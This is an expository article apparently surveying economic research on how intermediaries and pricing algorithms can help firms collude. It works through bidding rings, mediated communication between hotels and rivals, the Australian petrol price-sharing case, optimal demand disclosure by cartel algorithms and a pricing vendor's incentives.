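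If the town published only the winner's name and bid, a firm told to bid 100 could bid just under 100 at less risk. If the other firm bid 90, the cheating firm would lose the auction and nobody would know it had disobeyed. It would pay the penalty only when it won, so its expected payoff would be 3/4 × (40 − 15) = 18.75, more than the 15 from obeying.

Changing the probabilities doesn't solve this problem. A firm told to make the highest bid that ever wins under a scheme can bid slightly less, which changes the result only when the other firm is bidding just as high. Otherwise the firm would have lost anyway, and the lower bid leaves no trace. The firm can therefore act as if it knew the winning bid. The scheme can then support a bid of at most 90, the same as without secrets, so the intermediary's private recommendations bring no gain.

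Kawai and colleagues prove that the same is true when firms take turns. In the example with bids between 88 and 100, a designated loser could bid 94, win half the time and pay the penalty of 30 only if it won. Its expected gain would be 1/2 × (34 − 30) = 2, so it would make that bid.

Publishing only the winner's name would give the ring even less information. Two firms that meant to tie couldn't tell whether the winner had won the tie-breaking draw or had slightly undercut the other. They would have to agree on a winner in advance and treat any other name as proof of cheating. With a penalty of 15, this caps the winning bid at 75. Private recommendations still don't help, because the ring can't detect a failed attempt to cheat.

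A town that suspects collusion might therefore pay less if it stopped publishing losing bids. But outsiders also use those bids to detect cartels. The Kumatori residents told the court that the bids in some auctions were suspiciously close together. The court didn't accept this as proof and relied mainly on how close the winning bids were to the reserve price, which can be measured without the losing bids.

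Losing bids can still help detect cartels. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2021), in an earlier version of *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, cite Sylvain Chassang and colleagues, who found surprisingly few losing bids very close to the winning one in auctions elsewhere in Japan. A competitive firm that regularly won by a wide margin would raise its bids, so this pattern suggests collusion. The pattern fits rings that hide the winning bid, although a ring might also leave a gap to avoid mistakes. A common test for cartels looks for unusually stable prices, but a ring that randomises its bids on large jobs could pass it.

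### Taking turns or sharing the chance to win

*Mediated Collusion* and the Kumatori paper agree that private recommendations can raise a ring's profits if all bids become public, as they did in Kumatori, but not if only the winning bid does. The papers differ in how the ring divides up the work.

Ortner and colleagues focus on schemes that treat the firms alike in every auction, regardless of who won the previous one. In the best such scheme for two firms, the intermediary never recommends a bid that is certain to lose, the firms sometimes tie, and their bids are almost uncorrelated. In the Obara auction, by contrast, four of the five bids were above the reserve price and were never meant to win.

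In the basic model, a ring does better by sharing the chance to win than by taking turns. With two firms and a penalty of 30, both can openly bid 100, because a firm that cheats gains only 20, the other half of the profit of 40. If they take turns, the winning bid can't openly exceed 90, because the designated loser expects nothing from today's auction and so gains more by cheating. The difference is smaller in a larger ring. If nine firms tie, the same penalty supports an open bid of about 94.

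Taking turns makes more sense when bids are expensive to prepare or firms already have a backlog of work. Kawai and colleagues show that, with these costs, the best scheme can have firms take turns for many auctions in a row. In Kumatori, only the champion had to estimate the cost of a job.

In the 2021 version of the Kumatori model, two firms that submit equal bids can decide between themselves which one wins, while in the 2024 version the winner of a tie is random. Secret bids can raise profits under both rules, so the result doesn't depend on the ring's control over ties.

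Kawai and colleagues suggest that pricing algorithms could play the same role as the intermediaries in these rings. If so, a public authority may be less able to weaken the scheme by publishing less. Kumatori's ring learned its members' bids from the town, but a pricing company might see its users' prices through its own software, unless it relies on users to report them honestly.

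## A mediator that depends on what its users report

An intermediary without access to a hotel's systems has to ask the hotel how many enquiries it had last week or what it pays to clean a room. The hotel may lie, for example by exaggerating its demand so that its competitor charges more.

Game theorists analyse this problem using the communication equilibrium, a concept that Koessler and Skreta credit to the economists Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges. The mediator commits in advance to a rule for turning reports into recommendations. Each player then learns its private information, called its type, and privately reports a type to the mediator. The mediator applies the rule, which may include a random draw, and privately recommends an action to each player, who is free to ignore it. In *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986), Myerson defines a communication equilibrium as one where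 no player expects to gain by manipulating its reports or its actions.

This concept also covers communication without a mediator. By the revelation principle, a standard theorem, any outcome that players could reach by exchanging messages in some other way could also arise from honest reports to a mediator whose recommendations everyone follows. So if no mediator can get two hotels to share a fact, they won't share it in a phone call either.

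### Lying and then disobeying

The truthfulness and obedience constraints have to be checked together, because a user who would lose by only lying or only disobeying might gain by doing both. Economists call this combination a double deviation.

*Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) gives an example with two firms that choose how much to produce. In a version with round numbers, the market price is 300 minus the firms' total output. Each firm can make up to 90 units, and its cost per unit is 0 with probability 0.8 and 200 with probability 0.2. A low-cost firm always makes 90 units. A high-cost firm wants to make about 33 units if its rival also has high costs, but only 5 if its rival has low costs.

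If the firms announced their costs publicly, a high-cost firm would claim to have low costs. A high-cost rival that believed this would cut its output from 33 units to 5. The liar would expect to earn 471, compared with 242 for telling the truth.

A mediator can remove this temptation. It recommends 90 units to any firm that reports low costs. It recommends 33 units to a firm that reports high costs if the other firm does too, and 5 units otherwise. A high-cost firm then has these options:

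| What the high-cost firm does | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly and obeys | 242 |
| Claims low costs and obeys, making 90 units | −5,670 |
| Claims low costs and disobeys, making 13.5 units | 182 |

The double deviation is the only one that seriously tempts a firm, but the firm still earns more by being honest. A firm that claims low costs gets the same recommendation every time, so it learns nothing about its rival before choosing its output. Without any communication, a high-cost firm would earn 162.

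Goltsman and Pavlov mention that the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American refiners from 1928 to 1936, may have kept its members' data confidential for a similar reason.

### Why hotels might share their demand but not their costs

Hotels compete on price, which changes what a mediator can get them to reveal. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study games where each player's payoff is

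(α + φθ + ρA − a/2) × a + (β + ψθ) × A + g(θ).

Here a is the player's own action, such as its price, A is the sum of the other players' actions, and θ is the player's type. In the first bracket, α is the player's basic preferred action, φ is the effect of its type on that preference, and ρ is how much it wants to raise its own action when others raise theirs. The term −a/2 makes each further increase in the action less profitable. The second bracket is the direct effect of the others' actions, which is β for everyone plus an amount ψθ that depends on type. The last term, g(θ), depends only on the player's type, so it doesn't affect any decision. The player's best action is α + φθ + ρA.

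To apply this to hotels, suppose a hotel with price a and cost c per room fills d − a/2 + rA rooms, where d is its demand and r measures how many guests it gains when its competitors raise their prices. If only the hotel knows its demand, φ = 1 and ψ = 0. If only the hotel knows its costs, φ = 1/2 and ψ = −r, because each guest it gains from competitors is less profitable when its costs are high.

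Dai and Merotto compare φ with ρφ + ψ, which measures how a player's type affects the value it places on higher actions by others. If the two have opposite signs, no mediator can change the outcome from what it would be without communication, whatever the distribution of types. This is the case for private costs, where φ is 1/2 and ρφ + ψ is r/2 − r = −r/2. For private demand, φ is 1 and ρφ + ψ is r, so a mediator may be able to change the outcome.

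Suppose two hotels each have a demand of 100, r is 1/4, and costs average 40. Without communication, a hotel with costs of 20 charges 150 and makes 130 on each room, while a hotel with costs of 60 charges 170 and makes 110. To get the low-cost hotel to admit its costs are low, a mediator has to compensate it, because the admission will lead its competitor to charge less and take some of its guests. But the high-cost hotel loses less from each lost guest, so any reward that satisfies the low-cost hotel would tempt the high-cost one to report low costs too. This is true whether the reward is information or money, and Dai and Merotto note that communication remains impossible even if the mediator can pay for reports.

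The incentives are better aligned when hotels have private information about demand. If costs are zero and demand averages 100, a hotel with a demand of 80 makes about 113 on each room, and one with a demand of 120 makes about 153. A suitable reward can persuade the low-demand hotel to report its demand truthfully without tempting the high-demand hotel to report low demand too.

Firms can also share information about their private costs more easily when they compete on quantity, as in Goltsman and Pavlov's example. There, a report of low costs makes the rival produce less, and low-cost firms benefit most from that.

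### Paying for honesty with information

A mediator without money has to pay for honesty with information, and it may not have enough. When φ and ρφ + ψ don't have opposite signs, Dai and Merotto prove that it can influence n players if and only if

|μ − θₑ| > |G| / (ρ|φ|/(2(1 − ρ(n − 1))) + |ρφ + ψ|),

where μ is the average type, θₑ is the relevant extreme type, and G is what an average player would gain from a small increase in the others' actions. For hotels that all benefit from higher competing prices, the relevant extreme is the lowest possible demand. A hotel with very little demand loses least when its competitor charges less, so it is the easiest to pay.

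In the example with two hotels and zero costs, G is 33.3 and the right-hand side is 80. The lowest possible demand therefore has to be below 20, a fifth of the average. If demand only varies between 50 and 150, the hotels can't credibly tell each other anything, with or without a mediator.

Now suppose that demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200. Dai and Merotto construct a simple mechanism in which each hotel reports only whether its demand is below a cutoff, which is about 24 in this example. If both hotels report low demand, the mediator tells them so. Otherwise, it sends a standard message that says only that this didn't happen. (In the general version, it sometimes sends the standard message even when both report low demand.)

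A hotel that reports low demand therefore learns whether its competitor is also quiet. One that reports high demand always gets the standard message and learns nothing, but its competitor charges slightly more on average. Using Dai and Merotto's formulas, the choice looks like this:

| | Reports low demand | Reports high demand |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor's average price | 129.9 | 133.8 |
| Expected profit if demand is 10 | 958 | 944 |
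| Expected profit if demand is 24 | 1,650 | 1,650 |
| Expected profit if demand is 100 | 8,831 | 8,904 |

A hotel with a demand of 10 is better off reporting it honestly because it can then match its price to its competitor's demand. It charges 14 if the competitor's demand is also low and about 46 if not. If it lied, it would have to charge about 43 either way.

The mediator lets both hotels earn more than they would without it, but the average gain is only about 0.16%. If it could see their true demand and told each hotel everything, the gain would be about 3.3%. Dai and Merotto don't identify the best mechanism for unverified reports, so a more complicated one might do better, but they prove that none can match verified data in a case like this.

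Even with verified data, the mediator can't raise the hotels' average price if they set prices only once and can ignore its advice. The obedience constraint then keeps the average at about 133, the same as without a mediator, whereas a cartel maximising the hotels' joint profit would set prices averaging 200. The mediator can still change which nights are expensive.

Consumers may still lose. In a similar model of price competition with private demand, *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel, 2023) finds that consumers do best when the mediator discloses nothing.

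Having more competitors makes honest communication harder. If r is 0.1 and costs are zero, honest communication requires the lowest possible demand to be below about 29% of average demand when there are two hotels, and below 9% when there are five. Lower costs also make it harder, because each extra guest is more profitable and the hotels gain more by exaggerating their demand.

### Verified data, fees and punishments

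An intermediary that draws data directly from its users' systems doesn't have to persuade them to report honestly. Some pricing vendors have such automatic data feeds. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal model an algorithm that can respond directly to changes in competitors' demand.

When firms decide to share their data also matters. A hotel could give the intermediary access to its booking system before the season starts, when the hotel doesn't yet know which weeks will be busy. Dai and Merotto find that firms that decide at this stage can earn as much in total as if the intermediary could see everything from the start.

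They illustrate the difference with private information about quality. A better breakfast, say, raises both what guests will pay and what each room costs the hotel. Suppose 20% of the effect is on demand and 80% on costs. With two hotels and r = 1/4, both would gain by agreeing in advance to share this information. But once they knew their own quality, no mediator could get them to report it honestly. If the information were only about costs, sharing it wouldn't raise their total profits even if the intermediary could verify it.

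Another option is to charge a fee that depends on what the user reports. Bonatti and colleagues study a mediator that knows the state of the market but not each firm's private demand. They consider only mechanisms in which recommendations, demand and market conditions follow a joint normal distribution. Without report-dependent fees, the mediator can pass on what it knows about the market but can't use one firm's report to advise another. It can't reward honesty with more precise information, because a firm gets equally precise information whatever it reports.

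By charging fees, the mediator can give firms the most profitable advice they are willing to follow. For the two hotels with zero costs, if the mediator gives both full information, the formula implies that an average hotel should pay about 9 more for each extra unit of demand it reports. This cancels what the hotel would gain by exaggerating its demand to make its competitor charge more. If the firms jointly own the mediator, it can return the average fee to them without weakening their incentive to report honestly.

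Dai and Merotto's impossibility result depends on several assumptions that may not hold for real intermediaries. The firms in the model play only once, so nobody can punish a hotel next month for lying today. In repeated play, a mediator could notice that a hotel claims to be busy suspiciously often, and Aoyagi's result shows how much the threat of future punishment can achieve when the players' combined observations are accurate enough. The model also assumes that one firm's type reveals nothing about another's, but two hotels on the same seafront probably fill up for the same conferences, so the intermediary could compare their reports. Finally, the model assumes that nobody can check a report, whereas AC-Treuhand offered audits.

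### When one petrol chain left a price-sharing platform

A mediator also becomes less useful if some competitors don't take part. In the example with five hotels and r = 0.1, communication is possible only if the lowest possible demand is below about 9% of the average when all five use the mediator, or below 3% when only four do. With three, it is impossible. The remaining users have less to learn from each other, but they gain just as much from raising a competitor's price.

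Dai and Merotto studied this question partly because of an Australian case in which one petrol chain left a platform that its competitors continued to use. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, explain that five major chains uploaded the price at each of their stations every 15 or 30 minutes and could see all the others' prices. Drivers couldn't see the data. Informed Sources, the data company that ran the platform, didn't recommend prices. False reports would have been easy to spot, since petrol stations display their prices.

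In August 2014, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission alleged that the chains could use the platform to propose price increases and monitor each other's responses. The parties settled in December 2015, and Coles, one of the chains, agreed to leave the platform when its contract expired in April 2016. It also promised not to use a similar service for five years, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026).

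Informed Sources responded by sending people to record prices at Coles stations. They covered 75 stations a day at first and later 98. The company passed the prices on to the four remaining chains, so those chains could still follow Coles, but Coles almost certainly no longer had up-to-date prices for them.

Prices rose, although the ACCC had expected more competition. Byrne and colleagues used daily prices from Melbourne stations between May 2015 and December 2017. Petrol prices there jump every few weeks and then gradually fall, so the researchers compared margins over the wholesale price at the same stage of this cycle before and after Coles left. Coles's margin rose by an average of 5.9 Australian cents per litre and its four rivals' by 3.4 cents. Coles also changed its prices less often. In the first tenth of the cycle, the average number of price cuts at its stations fell from 1.7 to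 0.5, while its rivals cut their prices as often as before.

Byrne and colleagues argue that being unable to react quickly helped Coles commit to a high price. In a version of their model, two stations each have costs of 100 cents per litre and charge 108 when they set prices simultaneously. If one has to set its price first and the other sees that price before choosing its own, the first charges 112 and the second 110. The first station is willing to charge more because it knows that the other will respond by raising its own price. The first station's market share falls from 50% to 37.5%, but its profit still rises by an eighth, and the other station's profit rises by more than half.

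The evidence on profits is weaker than the evidence on prices. Byrne and colleagues estimate that the chains' combined annual profits rose by 33 million Australian dollars, with daily profits up 4% at Coles and 38–77% at its rivals. These estimates rely on a model of where drivers buy petrol and on a consumer survey with only 180 respondents in Melbourne in 2015 and 165 in 2017. In the survey, the share of respondents who usually bought from Coles fell from 44% to 30%.

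The price estimates also lack an unaffected city for comparison. Coles left the platform nationwide, so the study compares Melbourne before and after the exit. Byrne and colleagues found no other major changes in the market at the time, but Coles's prices started to diverge from its rivals' in March 2016, a month before its contract expired. The ACCC had retained two of the study's authors for the case, and 7-Eleven, one of the chains, had retained another.

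The case shows that removing one user from a platform can make matters worse. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024), in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, also find in a theoretical model that removing only one participant may not disrupt coordination. According to the University of Liverpool, their early follow-up work suggests that leaving more than one firm uninformed might disrupt it. The petrol case doesn't test Dai and Merotto's theory, in which excluding a firm makes it harder for the others to report honestly but leaves average prices unchanged, because the chains were sharing prices that anyone could check, and what seems to have mattered was how quickly they could react.

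Removing a hotel from a pricing service that hides its data could have a different effect. The hotel would lose the service's recommendations, but it could still look up competitors' rates on a booking site. It would react more slowly mainly if the software had been changing the hotel's prices automatically.

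## A pricing algorithm that alone observes demand

An intermediary that reads demand directly from its users' booking systems still has to decide how much to tell them. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) work out what a pricing algorithm that alone sees demand should reveal to maximise the firms' joint profit.

In the main model, several firms sell an identical product and set prices repeatedly. All customers buy from the cheapest firm, and firms that tie for the lowest price split the market equally. Before each round, the algorithm observes demand and sends every firm the same message. The firms know the rule that turns demand into messages, and after each round they see every firm's price.

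The algorithm therefore hides only demand. Since the message is public, each firm knows what its competitors have been told to charge. If one firm undercuts the others, they notice at once and punish it by cutting their prices to cost forever. The algorithm doesn't monitor or punish firms. The model shows what hiding demand can achieve on its own, but it is no guide to markets where rivals can't see each other's discounts.

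### Why booms tempt firms to cheat

The model builds on *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), which studies a cartel whose members can all see current demand. A firm that undercuts the others in a boom captures an unusually large market, but its punishment is the loss of future profits, which depend on average demand and so are no larger than usual. Cheating is therefore most tempting when demand is high.

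The cartel can survive a boom by lowering its price until undercutting is no longer worthwhile. Rotemberg and Saloner find that above a certain level of demand, the cartel's price falls as demand rises. They call this a price war, although nobody has cheated and the firms are still colluding.

They support the theory with evidence from American railroads in the 1880s, the car industry in the 1950s and cement, whose price tended to fall when the economy was strong. But according to Sugaya and Wolitzky, later studies have mostly found that cartel prices rise and fall with demand.

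### The most a cartel can earn in one period

Suppose there are n firms, the cartel expects to earn V per period in future, and it is trying to earn Π today. A firm that charges the agreed price gets Π/n today and V/n in every later period. A firm that slightly undercuts gets all of Π today and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of δ, charging the agreed price is at least as good when

Π/n + (δ/(1 − δ)) × V/n ≥ Π.

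Multiplying by n and rearranging gives the largest profit the cartel can sustain in any one period:

Π ≤ δV/((1 − δ)(n − 1)).

This cap doesn't depend on today's demand. When the firms know that demand is high, monopoly profit may exceed the cap, and the cartel then has to accept a lower profit.

The expected future profit V and the cap depend on each other. A cartel that earns less in booms has a lower V, which lowers the cap and forces it to earn still less in booms. Sugaya and Wolitzky look for the highest V that the cartel can expect to earn under the cap that V implies.

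If δ is below (n − 1)/n, the cap is lower than V for every positive V, so the cartel can't sustain any profit. This threshold is the same as in a market where demand never changes, and no disclosure rule can lower it.

### What to tell two firms

In this example, two firms have no costs and a discount factor of 0.55. Busy and quiet periods are equally likely. At a price of p, customers buy 10 − p units in a busy period and 6 − p in a quiet one. A monopolist would charge 5 in a busy period and earn 25, and charge 3 in a quiet period and earn 9. The cap is 0.55/0.45 × V, or about 1.22V.

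If the algorithm reveals demand every time, the firms can earn the full 9 in quiet periods but only the cap in busy ones. Average profit must then satisfy

V = 1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 1.22V,

which gives V ≈ 11.6 and a cap of about 14.1. To keep profit down to 14.1 in a busy period, the firms have to charge about 1.70, little more than half their price in a quiet period.

If the algorithm reveals nothing, the firms know only that demand is 8 − p on average. They charge 4 every time and expect to earn 4 × (8 − 4) = 16. This is below the cap, which is now about 19.6, so neither firm wants to cheat. The cartel earns much more than with full disclosure because its members never know when there is a boom.

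Since 16 is well below the cap, the algorithm can afford to reveal something. Suppose that it always reports a busy period as "high", and reports a quiet period truthfully with probability q and as "high" otherwise. A firm that receives the message "high" then believes the period is busy with probability

w = (1/2)/(1/2 + (1 − q)/2) = 1/(2 − q).

It therefore expects demand of x − p, where x = 6 + 4w. The best price for the cartel is x/2, which earns x²/4 on average. The message "high" arrives in a fraction 1 − q/2 of periods, and in the rest the firms know that demand is low and earn 9. Average profit is therefore

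V = (q/2) × 9 + (1 − q/2) × x²/4,

which simplifies to 15 + 2w. More honesty about quiet periods raises w and so raises profit, but it also makes the message "high" more tempting to exploit. The algorithm should raise q until the profit after "high" just reaches the cap:

(6 + 4w)²/4 = (0.55/0.45) × (15 + 2w).

The solution is w ≈ 0.745, so q ≈ 0.66. The algorithm reports about two thirds of quiet periods truthfully and the rest as busy. After a "high" report, the firms expect demand of about 8.98 − p, charge 4.49 and earn 20.15 on average, which equals the cap. Overall, they earn about 16.5.

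| What the algorithm reveals | Price in a quiet period | Price in a busy period | Average industry profit | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 | 1.70 | 11.6 | 19.5 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| The most profitable mixture | 3 or 4.49 | 4.49 | 16.5 | 9.3 |

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay.

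A firm that receives the message "high" expects to gain about 10.1 today by undercutting, and would lose about the same amount in future profits. If it knew that the period was busy, it would expect to gain 12.4 and would undercut. The message leaves a one-in-four chance that the period is quiet, which lowers the expected gain enough to deter the firm.

However, when the algorithm reports a quiet period as busy, the firms charge 4.49 instead of 3 and earn 6.8 instead of 9. But if it always reported quiet periods accurately, "high" would always mean a busy period, and the firms could no longer charge 4.49 in busy periods without one of them cheating. The scheme therefore works only if the algorithm is committed to its rule and the firms believe that it is. A manager can be willing to follow the algorithm even when they know exactly how often it misreports demand.

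In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, Wang and Ye (2026) test this kind of rule on simple pricing programs that learn by trial and error.

### The cutoff rule

Demand usually has more than two levels. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that when it varies continuously, the most profitable policy is upper censorship. The algorithm reveals the exact level of demand if it is below a cutoff, and otherwise reveals only that it is above the cutoff. In either case, the firms charge the monopoly price for the demand they expect given the message.

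The algorithm sets the cutoff so that average demand above it is s*, the level at which monopoly profit equals the cap. Below s*, information raises the cartel's profit because the firms can match their price to demand. In the example, monopoly profit is a quarter of the square of expected demand, so it rises faster as expected demand grows. A cartel that can tell demand of 6 from demand of 8 earns 9 or 16, an average of 12.5, while one that knows only the average of 7 earns 12.25.

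Above s*, the cap keeps the firms' profit the same, so telling them that demand is even higher gains nothing. The algorithm instead pools the highest levels of demand with those just below s*, bringing the average down to s*. It keeps the lowest levels separate, because knowing that demand is very low still helps the firms set prices.

*Censorship as optimal persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2022) gives a general condition for such policies when the sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver expects the state to be. Upper censorship is best for every probability distribution exactly when the sender's marginal benefit from a higher expectation is single-peaked, meaning it never rises again after it starts to fall. A cartel meets this condition because its marginal benefit rises until expected demand reaches s* and then drops to zero.

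To see the rule at work, suppose that demand is s − p and s is equally likely to be anywhere between 6 and 10, again with two firms and a discount factor of 0.55. The cutoff is then about 7.84 and s* is about 8.92. The prices are:

| Demand level (s) | Monopoly price | Cartel price with full disclosure | Cartel price with upper censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
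| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.46 |
| 9 | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4.46 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 2.49 | 4.46 |

Under upper censorship, the price is 4.46 in about 54% of periods. It varies only when demand is weak, and then never exceeds 3.92. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that this unusual pattern of one rigid high price, a gap, and a range of flexible lower prices could help investigators recognise such a cartel.

When demand is 8, the cartel charges more than a monopolist would, even though it would earn more that day by charging 4. The firms can't tell whether demand is 8 or 10, and overpricing at 8 lets them charge 4.46 at 10. Otherwise, they would have to cut their price at 10 to 2.49 or less.

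Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the censored price is never below the fully disclosed price in their main model, as long as the monopoly price rises with demand. Selectively hiding demand therefore always hurts consumers compared with revealing it.

### What consumers lose

How much the algorithm harms consumers depends on what the firms could find out without it. In the example with two levels of demand, forcing the algorithm to reveal everything would roughly double average consumer surplus, from 9.3 to 19.5. Shutting it down would raise average consumer surplus only to 10, because firms that know nothing about current demand can still collude on a price of 4.

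The outcome also depends on how close the cartel is to breaking down. If the discount factor is at least about 0.595, the two firms can resist cheating even when they know demand is high. The algorithm then reveals everything and the firms always charge the monopoly price, so an order to disclose the data would change nothing.

More generally, if there are n firms and the interest rate per period is R, collusion is possible only when R × (n − 1) is at most 1. Hiding information from the firms is useful only when R × (n − 1) is also greater than the average monopoly profit divided by the highest monopoly profit. In the example, this ratio is 17/25, or 0.68. Two firms therefore need secrecy only at interest rates between 68% and 100% per period, and ten firms only between about 7.6% and 11%.

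These rates look far too high for firms that can respond to a price cut within a day, but a low discount factor can also represent other weaknesses in a cartel. Rotemberg and Saloner use low discount factors in their examples to compensate for the unrealistic assumption that punishment lasts forever.

Secrecy is also more useful if demand has rare, very high peaks. If the best period were worth twenty times the average, two firms would need secrecy at any interest rate above 5%. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention the Kumatori ring, which withheld the building plans from its other bidders only for the huge Obara project. The example fits loosely, because those bidders knew the project was large but lacked a good estimate of its cost.

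Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cartel profits rise and prices become more flexible when there are fewer firms, when the firms are more patient, or when the algorithm predicts demand more accurately. Each change makes cheating less attractive relative to future profits, so the algorithm can safely reveal more about demand. Adding a third firm to the example would raise the minimum discount factor needed for collusion from 1/2 to 2/3 and end the collusion.

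When demand is linear and firms are uncertain about its level, as in these examples, more flexible prices hurt consumers. An algorithm that identified busy and quiet periods correctly only 80% of the time would earn the cartel about 16.28 on average and leave consumers with a surplus of 9.59. A perfect algorithm would raise profit to 16.49 and lower consumer surplus to 9.27. Under the best disclosure policy, each extra unit of profit lowers consumer surplus by 1.5 units.

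Sugaya and Wolitzky's earlier work on privacy in cartels includes an example where better demand predictions can help consumers, because the firms see the predictions and have to cut prices in booms. An algorithm that chooses what to reveal to the firms can avoid those price cuts.

The effect on consumers can also reverse if, instead of demand, the algorithm observes a cost that all firms share, such as the wholesale price of fuel. Cheating is most tempting when costs are low, so the algorithm reveals high costs and pools low ones. With linear demand, a more accurate algorithm benefits consumers. So does having fewer firms, or more patient ones, as long as they would be colluding anyway. More information lets the cartel pass on more of its cost savings, and consumers gain because they buy more when the product is cheap.

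Sugaya and Wolitzky also ask which disclosure rule would be best for consumers if firms still colluded as profitably as they could. When demand is linear and the firms don't know its strength, the best rule is to tell them only whether demand is above or below a cutoff. If they learn that it is below, they charge the monopoly price for the demand they then expect. If it is above, they have to charge less than the monopoly price to stop one another from cheating.

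### When today's demand predicts tomorrow's

In the examples so far, demand in one period does not help predict demand in the next. Sugaya and Wolitzky also study demand that tends to persist. They assume everyone learns the true level of demand at the end of each period, for instance from their sales.

The algorithm still uses upper censorship, but the cutoff depends on recent demand. After a period of strong demand, the firms already expect another and are more tempted to cheat, so the algorithm reveals less. After a period of weak demand, it can reveal more.

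If demand last period was so strong that the firms would be tempted to cheat even without new information, the algorithm reveals nothing and recommends a price below the monopoly level. Some of the price cuts in Rotemberg and Saloner's model then reappear, but they follow strong demand in the previous period and don't depend on current demand.

More persistent demand can lead the algorithm to reveal either less or more. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, two firms have a discount factor of 0.55 and demand is either 1 − p or 2 − p. When the chance of demand staying the same is between 50% and about 73%, the algorithm always reveals something about low demand. Between about 73% and 86%, it reveals nothing after a strong period. Above about 86%, the firms expect such high future profits after a strong period that they are less willing to risk them, and the algorithm starts to reveal more.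 From about 90%, it reveals everything.

### When products differ

The two seafront hotels don't sell identical products, and this changes the result. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if the firms' products differ somewhat and demand is linear, the algorithm should reveal everything it observes. They assume that the firms punish cheating by returning to ordinary competition.

When products are identical, a firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market, so the gain from cheating is always proportional to the cartel's profit. The cap on profit is therefore the same however high demand is. Hotels differ, so one that offers a small discount wins only some of its competitor's guests. This lets the cartel set its price only a little below the monopoly level on a busy night and still earn more than on an ordinary night.

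For example, suppose a hotel charging p fills s − p + p′/2 rooms, where p′ is the other hotel's price and s is equally likely to be 6 or 10. Costs are zero and the discount factor is only 0.4. On quiet nights the hotels can charge the monopoly price of 6. On busy nights the monopoly price is 10 and the competitive price about 6.7, but the hotels can sustain at most about 9.2. Since they lose so little by knowing the night is busy, there is no reason for the algorithm to hide it.

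In a January 2026 draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky concluded that with differentiated products the algorithm should generally hide a middle range of demand. In the March version, they conclude instead that it should disclose demand fully. When demand is just high enough that the firms need a lower price, a tiny cut from the monopoly price barely reduces their profit, so profit continues to rise smoothly with demand. With identical products, profit abruptly stops rising at the cap, and this sharp bend makes hiding demand worthwhile.

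A hotel with only a few empty rooms can't accept all the guests that a discount would attract, so it may be less tempted to cut its price on a very busy night than the main model implies. For identical products with limited capacity, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the best policy can be to hide either high or low demand.

The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for products such as fuel or a standard chemical, where customers switch suppliers over tiny price differences and each supplier could serve the whole market. It is weaker for hotels and apartments, even though Sugaya and Wolitzky find the limited evidence on RealPage broadly consistent with their predictions.

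### Why the messages are public

The algorithm might do better by sending each firm a different message. In the examples above, a firm that knows the rule and receives the message "high" can predict its competitor's price exactly. Random private recommendations would remove that certainty, as in the models of bidding rings. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that such recommendations can improve on public messages.

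They leave out private messages partly because the mathematics is "generally intractable" when demand is also uncertain. They also point out that public messages and predictable prices make the scheme more robust. A firm that finds out its competitor's price before setting its own learns nothing new, so it has no more reason to cheat. With private recommendations, a firm could learn from its competitor's price exactly when undercutting would be profitable.

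The model also leaves out anything firms know about demand from their own customers. A firm that already knew it was a busy night would be harder to keep uninformed about demand.

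## A software vendor that sells price advice and can withdraw it

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, the algorithm serves a cartel. A real pricing company pursues its own profit from subscriptions, and its users may have no agreement with one another. Harrington and Ortner ask whether such a company would still push its users' prices above the competitive level.

### What the vendor sells

In their model, many small firms sell similar products in a large number of market segments. For seafront hotels, one segment might be family rooms at half-term and another single rooms on a Tuesday. A hotel's sales in a segment are

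a − bp + dP,

where a is the strength of demand, p is the hotel's own price and P is the average price of its competitors. The number b measures how many guests the hotel loses by charging more, and d how many it gains when its competitors charge more, with b larger than d. In every period some segments are strong and others weak. The hotels can't tell which are which, but the vendor can.

The vendor sets a licence fee and chooses a rule that turns demand into recommended prices. Each hotel decides whether to pay, and the vendor can refuse to serve it. Subscribers then receive a recommended price for every segment and decide whether to charge it. A hotel without the software charges the same price in every segment. The vendor knows what its subscribers charged in the past, but the hotels don't need to know each other's past prices.

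Suppose that b is 1, d is 1/2, rooms cost nothing to provide, and a is 120 in half the segments and 180 in the rest. Without the vendor, each hotel charges (μ + bc)/(2b − d), where μ is average demand and c is the cost per room. This gives a price of 100.

The competitive benchmark is what the hotels would charge if each could see demand and wrote its own software. They would charge 80 in weak segments and 120 in strong ones, still an average of 100. A cartel with the same information would charge 120 and 180, an average of 150.

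### Why the vendor leaves the average price alone

Suppose for now that subscribers always charge the recommended price. Hotels would earn more if the vendor recommended prices close to the cartel's, but a hotel will pay at most the difference between its profit with the software and its profit if it alone stopped using it. A higher average price raises both profits, so it need not raise what the hotel will pay.

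| Average recommended price | Subscriber's profit before the fee | Profit of a hotel that stays out | Highest fee a hotel would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,450 | 10,000 | 450 |
| 110 | 10,900 | 10,506 | 394 |
| 120 | 11,250 | 11,025 | 225 |
| 150 | 11,700 | 12,656 | none |

When the average rises from 100 to 110, a subscriber earns 450 more, but a hotel that doesn't subscribe earns 506 more because it can undercut the others. At the cartel's average of 150, no hotel would take the software even for free. The vendor therefore does best with an average of 100, the competitive level.

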